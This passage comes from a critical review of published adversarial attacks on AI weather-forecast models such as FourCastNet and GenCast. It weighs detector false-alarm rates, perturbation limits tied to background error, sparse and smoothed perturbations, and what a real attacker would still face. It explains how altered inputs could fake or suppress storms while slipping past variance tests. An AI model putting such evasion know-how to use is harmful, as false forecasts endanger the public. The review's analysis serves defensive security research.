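| STPGD | 0.0226 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| FGSM | 0.1000 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Noise | 0.1709 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The scores from the PCA-based detector and LOF rise strictly with perturbation size, while those from Isolation Forest hardly depend on it. So, at least on this dataset, the norm predicts detectability for only some detectors.

Even in the first two detectors, where the pattern is clear, size may not be the cause. The six attacks fall in almost the same order on the spatial realism score as they do by size, from 0.0018 for FABLE to 0.0435 for noise. A detector responding only to distorted spatial patterns could have produced the same ranking. Telling the two explanations apart would require perturbations of equal size but different realism, like those in the thermometer example.

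F1 scores also hide the false alarms. Precision and recall together determine how many there are for each altered input, by the formula recall × (1/precision − 1). The result is about 0.03 for the PCA-based detector, 0.30 for LOF and 0.50 for Isolation Forest, whichever attack the detector faces. Deng and colleagues do not state how many genuine inputs the test contained. If it had as many genuine inputs as altered ones, the figures for FABLE would be:

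| Detector | Altered inputs flagged | Genuine inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-based | 7% | about 4% |
| LOF | 53% | about 30% |
| Isolation Forest | 95% | about 51% |

Isolation Forest catches almost all adversarial inputs partly because it also flags half of the genuine data. On an even mix of genuine and adversarial inputs, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, so Isolation Forest's 0.77 is only a modest improvement. LOF's F1 of 0.58 against FABLE is below that 0.67 baseline, although LOF does distinguish the two groups to some extent.

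Real attacks would be far rarer than in such a test. If one input in 1,000 came from FABLE, Isolation Forest would raise about 500 alarms for every real attack. The PCA-based detector would raise far fewer alarms but miss 13 of every 14 attacks. With any of the three detectors, only about one alarm in 500 to 600 would be correct. A forecasting service could therefore learn little about how far to trust an alarm from the gap between F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.77.

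Deng and colleagues conclude that FABLE is the hardest attack to detect with all three methods. Their results support this for the PCA-based detector and LOF. With Isolation Forest, FABLE and STPGD tie on F1, and the detector caught FABLE slightly more often than STPGD (95 per cent against 94).

### Hiding within the error of the weather data

Weather models start from a best estimate of conditions at every point on a grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate through data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, balloons, ships and land stations with a recent short-range forecast. The estimate always contains some error. The gap between the short-range forecast and the final estimate, known as the background error, is a natural standard for judging a perturbation.

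Imgrund and colleagues used this yardstick in their attack on GenCast. They limited the noise added to each weather variable to 0.25 per cent, relative to the background error, and required the added changes to average zero. They reason that about 100 satellites feed the European forecasting centre's data, so one satellite should account for more than 1 per cent of the observation error. They therefore consider 0.25 per cent a cautious limit for an attacker who controls a single satellite, although they could not determine any one satellite's actual influence.

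According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which suggests a sparse attack. In the experiments, however, the percentages describe how much noise the attacker adds, not how many values he changes. He may alter every value on the grid, which holds more than five million values at each of two time steps.

The limit can be read in two ways. It could mean that the added noise may be at most 0.25 per cent as strong as the background error, which is minute. It could also mean that the added noise may raise the total noise by at most 0.25 per cent. Because independent errors combine through their squares, a rise of that size takes added noise about 7 per cent as strong as the background error (√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07). The description of the limit suggests the first reading, but the study's detection results fit the second much better. With five million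 values, a test of total variance can detect a rise of roughly a tenth of a per cent. Under the first reading, even the full allowance would raise the variance by less than a thousandth of a per cent. Yet the test detected 46 per cent of the temperature attacks by an older method, DP-Attacker, which on average produced extreme forecasts within the allowance.

The perturbation is well below the natural error on either reading, and the forecasts changed a lot. Imgrund and colleagues picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, chose a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days before that time. They measured the change in the median of five GenCast forecasts.

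| Variable | Average rise at 0.25% added noise | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 metres per second | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6 degrees Celsius | about 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 millimetres | below 0.05% |

These attacks pushed each variable as high as possible instead of towards a chosen value, so the study measures how far a forecast can move, not how close it can get to a target. Many of the largest forecast shifts would make a forecaster suspicious, even if the altered input blended in well.

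The forecasts in between can be more convincing. In one test, the attack removed the heavy rain that GenCast had correctly predicted for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020. In the altered sequence of forecasts, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land, as real storms sometimes do.

### What a test of variance can miss

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could notice the added noise, assuming that the defender knows the exact variance of the natural error and that this variance never changes. They used a chi-square test, which checks whether the variance of the data is higher than expected. For perturbations just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast, the test detected about 3 per cent of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks.

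These rates depended heavily on the quality of the attack's search. The two older attacks needed more noise to produce the same extremes, and the test caught most of them, more than 95 per cent in five of six cases. A detector that works against one attack may therefore fail against another that needs less noise for the same result.

The low detection rates also reflect a strict alarm threshold. A test of this kind flags altered data at least as often as genuine data, and this one caught only 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks, so its false alarm rate was at most 0.2 per cent. A defender who accepted more false alarms would catch more attacks, though the study does not show how many. The rates are therefore not comparable with those for FABLE, where the detectors may have flagged up to half of the genuine inputs.

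More importantly, variance measures only the strength of the noise. Natural errors also have patterns, because an error in one place usually comes with similar errors nearby and matching errors in related variables. A perturbation designed to push a forecast in one direction could have the right variance but the wrong pattern, as the alternating thermometer readings do. Imgrund and colleagues describe their perturbations as statistically indistinguishable from natural noise, but they tested only the variance, not spatial correlation or agreement between variables.

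The limit also applies to the grid as a whole, so an attacker who changed one variable at only 100 of the 65,160 grid points could change it at each point by about 25 times the permitted standard deviation. Under the second reading, this would be nearly twice the typical background error there.

### Fewer variables, a smaller area and smoother maps

In WAAPO, their second attack on FourCastNet, Arif and colleagues defined stealth mostly through sparsity. The attack alters only chosen variables and, optionally, only a chosen area. It also penalises values above a set maximum and rough maps, measuring roughness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring grid cells.

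In one test, the attacker could change only the temperature near the ground, one of the model's 20 variables, but could change it anywhere in the world. Arif and colleagues found that the resulting forecast looked much like the one from their unlimited attack. Restricting the variables therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only a little, though they show this with maps and don't report a target error. Restricting the area clearly reduced accuracy more, since the attack on the South American patch missed its target.

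As with the patch attack, individual changes can be large even when the total change is small. Arif and colleagues report that the single-variable attack had 56.5 per cent of the L2 size of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Because the attack changed only one of the 20 variables, the typical change to each temperature was 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations, which is two and a half times the typical change from the noise. If a standard deviation is about 21 kelvin, as in FABLE's global data, this is about 16 kelvin.

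Sparsity also makes the altered input less realistic. The attack left wind and air pressure unchanged, which Arif and colleagues count as a success, but both normally vary with temperature. A meteorologist would have reason to suspect data showing ground 16 kelvin warmer beneath unchanged air.

The smoothness penalty made the changes blend into the surrounding map instead of standing out as a coarse block. Target errors with and without the penalty are again not reported, so the test doesn't show how the penalty affected the attacker's ability to reach the target forecast.

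The limits on maximum values are harder to interpret. They are supposed to equal the highest value of each variable in a five-day forecast, but the published limits for 19 of the 20 variables are below 0.00001. In standardised data, values for ordinary weather often exceed 1. Limits this low would penalise practically every real map, so they could not separate plausible values from implausible ones.

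### The same calculation in meteorology

Meteorologists perform almost the same calculation for a different purpose. Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, so forecasters want to find which small errors in the starting data would grow fastest. For short forecasts, errors grow most in the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, as measured by the singular values described earlier. In the 1990s, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using such directions to build ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states.

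Once the weather has occurred, researchers can also use it as the target and search for a nearby starting state from which the model would have predicted it. This state is called an optimal initial condition. The same search is a targeted attack if the target is a storm that never happened.

If the perturbation is smaller than the uncertainty in the starting data and fits the patterns of that uncertainty, the atmosphere could have been in the altered state, as far as anyone can tell from the observations. The false forecast might then reflect the weather's own sensitivity to small changes and not a flaw in the model.

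One way to check whether the sensitivity is real is to give the same altered input to a conventional model that simulates atmospheric physics. If the physics-based model also predicts the storm, the sensitivity is probably real. If its forecast barely changes, the neural network has learned to respond to something that has little effect in nature, as the German wind power model seems to have done. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Arif and colleagues report this test, and Imgrund and colleagues discuss physics-based models only as a possible defence. Temperature shifts of 25 degrees in two days look too large to be natural error growth, but this is a guess without the test.

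### From research data to a working forecast

All three studies alter the finished grid, whereas a real attacker would control only some of the observations that go into it. Data assimilation would blend the altered observations with data from other instruments, and quality checks might reject some of the altered ones. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that their limit on added noise accounts for it. They did not pass altered satellite readings through an assimilation system, so their argument depends on their estimate of how much influence one satellite can have.

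Timing is another difficulty, because the attacker has to alter the data before anyone knows the final grid. In the published version of their study, Imgrund and colleagues suggest that he could base the perturbation on a forecast of that grid. Services also issue new forecasts with every update, so he would have to keep up the deception until people had acted on it. The repeated updates could help or hinder him, because each assimilation also carries information forward from earlier data.

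The attacks also require the model's parameters, which a service could keep private. An attacker without them would normally have to query the model many times. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries would take about 500 days if the model runs every 12 hours.

The models under attack were also simpler than a full forecasting service. The single-variable FourCastNet in the FABLE study had grid cells about 600 kilometres wide at the equator, and the GenCast tests used a one-degree grid and five forecasts per ensemble. A service that also runs a physics-based model could compare its forecast with the AI model's whenever either predicts an extreme. Imgrund and colleagues note that this check would not expose a concealed storm, because a forecast of calm weather gives nobody a reason to check. A disagreement over a predicted storm would not prove an attack either, since AI models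 sometimes predict real extremes earlier than conventional ones.

None of the three studies showed altered maps to working forecasters. Their claims that people would not notice the changes rest on norms, summary statistics and the researchers' own inspection of the maps.
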